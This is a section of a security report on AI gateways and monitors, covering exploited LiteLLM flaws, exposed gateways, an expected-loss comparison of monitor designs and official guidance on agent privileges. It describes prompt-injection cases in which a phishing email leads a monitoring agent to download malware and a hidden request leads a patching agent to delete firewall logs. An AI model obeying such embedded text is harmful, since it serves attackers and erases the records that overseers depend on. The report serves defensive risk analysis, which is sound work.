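| Flaw | What attackers could gain | Added to the KEV catalogue |
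|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The gateway's database and the credentials it manages | 8 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | The ability to run commands through the gateway | June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Use of tools connected to the gateway | 2 September 2026 |

Attackers could exploit the first flaw without logging in, and it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the US government's record of it. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit it began about 36 hours after its disclosure. ThaiCERT published that warning on 30 April, eight days before CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue.

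Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that attackers are exploiting the second flaw. Microsoft researchers saw attackers combine it with another flaw to steal keys for AI services and install cryptocurrency miners, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*. Miners are easy to notice because they use so much computing power, but an attacker who only copied the keys would be harder to detect.

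Owners had much longer to deal with the third flaw. *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a record from Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, gives a publication date of 8 July and names the version that fixes it. CISA listed the flaw as exploited eight weeks later, in a batch of seven that also included flaws in other AI software, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

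eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy systems run by the security company Wiz recorded live attacks on LiteLLM, including credential theft. Decoys show that attackers are looking for these gateways, but not how many real ones they have broken into.

Wiz also scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them, or nearly 290, accepted a default key or required no login. These are configuration errors, which patching would not fix.

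Wiz then used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code and found several flaws. One was in the feature that lets customers write their own checks on traffic, and it could give a logged-in user full control of the machine. This flaw is the closest thing to direct evidence against monitors in these reports, because it was in the checking feature itself. The login requirement would have done little to protect the roughly 290 gateways that anyone could enter.

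In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) urged users to patch immediately, and *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) identified the flaws as CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. On 6 December, the threat-tracking service OffSeq (2026) described another flaw, a critical one that lets an outsider read files without logging in.

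This record is bad, but it covers only one product. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway, according to Shriki, so attackers gain more from studying it. A rival with no listed flaws might be better written or might have had less attention.

### Security assistants that read hostile text

Some companies use AI agents for security work, such as sorting alerts or checking suspicious emails. These agents have to read text that attackers wrote, and they may treat it as instructions.

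The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a phishing message that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In another example, a malicious insider includes a request to delete firewall logs in an ordinary instruction to an agent that installs patches. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. Both examples are illustrations, not reported attacks, so they can't show how often this happens. This makes the evidence on security assistants even weaker than the evidence on gateways.

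The risk is still credible, and it may be harder to fix than an ordinary flaw. When a scanner mishandles a malformed file, its maker can correct the code, but the agencies say only that strong controls on an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks. The possible harm therefore depends heavily on the assistant's permissions. If the assistant can only write summaries, a hostile email may mislead the analyst who reads them, but if it can change firewall rules, the email's author may be able to change them too.

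### The missing rates

There are no public figures for how many organisations run AI gateways or monitors, or how many of those have been breached through one. Insurers have published no claims data for these products. The known cases are a pair of malicious releases and a few exploited flaws, so nobody can estimate q even roughly.

Insurers could measure this risk as they did for VPN appliances. Wiz's scan shows that outsiders can find exposed gateways, so an insurer could compare claims from customers with exposed gateways to claims from similar customers without them. But such a scan would miss gateways that are closed to the internet and monitors that read stored records. The resulting claim rate would reflect the most careless owners, so applying it to everyone else would be unfair.

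These reports include no case of an attacker taking over a separate monitor that only reads records. This is weak evidence that such monitors are safe, because few companies have run them for long and outsiders can't see them.

### A monitor without keys and a gateway with all of them

A product is worth having when b × p > k × q. Even without rates, this expected-loss condition can show which design features matter. For an AI agent, p covers the agent's own mistakes as well as attackers who manipulate it.

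The first design is a monitor that reads a copy of the record and has no keys or network access. The second is a gateway that checks all traffic and holds every key. Every input in this table is invented.

| | Monitor with a copy | Gateway with every key |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without it (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of incidents prevented (b) | 30% | 50% |
| Yearly chance that it is the way in (q) | 0.1% | 1% |
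| Relative cost of such a break-in (k) | 1 | 3 |
| Yearly risk with it | 3.5% + 0.1% = 3.6% | 2.5% + 3% = 5.5% |

The gateway prevents more incidents than the monitor with a copy, because it can block an action that the other would only report afterwards. But with these numbers, the company is still worse off with the gateway than with no monitor. The gateway's yearly chance of a break-in would have to be below about 0.8% for it to be better than no monitor, and below about 0.4% for it to be better than the monitor with a copy.

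The first design has low values of q and k because outsiders can't connect to it, and an attacker who manipulates it through the text it reads can't use it to send data out or steal keys from it. Its output should be equally limited, for example to a score and a short explanation, since a free-form report could carry secrets or hostile text to whoever reads it.

A monitor with no network access may have to use a weaker model on the company's own machines, which would lower b, because the strongest AI models are mostly available only as online services. As a compromise, a small separate program could send the record to one AI service, using a key that works for nothing else. The record would then leave the company, but an attacker who stole the key couldn't use it to reach other systems.

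A monitor without keys can also block actions if another program holds each action until the monitor returns a verdict. That program must be able to stop the agent, but it doesn't need to interpret hostile text, so it can be short and simple.

The table's comparison is also somewhat unfair to the gateway, because without one the applications have to hold the keys themselves. If a break-in at the gateway exposes all the keys and a break-in at an application exposes one, a gateway reduces the expected number of stolen keys when it is less likely to be broken into than a typical application. A well-kept gateway could meet that condition, especially if the applications are on developers' laptops.

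A company that needs a gateway anyway, perhaps to control costs, should count only the risk that the checks add. For LiteLLM, that would include the flaw in its checking feature but not the theft of keys through its database.

Owners can also lower k. If the gateway in the table held only short-lived keys with low spending limits, a break-in might do no more damage than an ordinary incident. That would put k at 1 and cut the yearly risk from 5.5% to 3.5%, slightly below that of the monitor with a copy.

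### Official advice on limiting privileges

Current government guidance points the same way. CISA (2026) and its partners released the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It is mostly about agents, but much of it applies equally to AI monitors. It warns that a collection of data and access keys in one place attracts attackers, and its recommendations include the following:

- Give each agent only the access its task requires, and replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends.
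- Keep agents from writing to the logs, and have a person review any request to delete them.
- Use several independent monitoring systems, and compare what agents report with what the system logs show.
- Separate agents that read information from agents that take action.
- Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

The last item favours halting an agent when its monitor fails over letting it run unwatched. That is sensible for an agent that can delete records, but a company might reasonably keep running one that only drafts text. Following the advice to monitor agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs would also make the stored monitoring records more valuable to a thief.

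The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice on 24 July for organisations that use AI agents in cyber defence. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that organisations should isolate these agents and check third-party components before using them. None of this advice comes with measurements of how much it reduces risk.

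Checking components takes time, which can conflict with quick patching. PyPI suggests that developers refuse any release less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within hours. But three days is twice as long as attackers took to start exploiting LiteLLM's first listed flaw. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that security fixes can skip the wait. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner of this kind, so the scanner's keys need the same limits as the gateway's.
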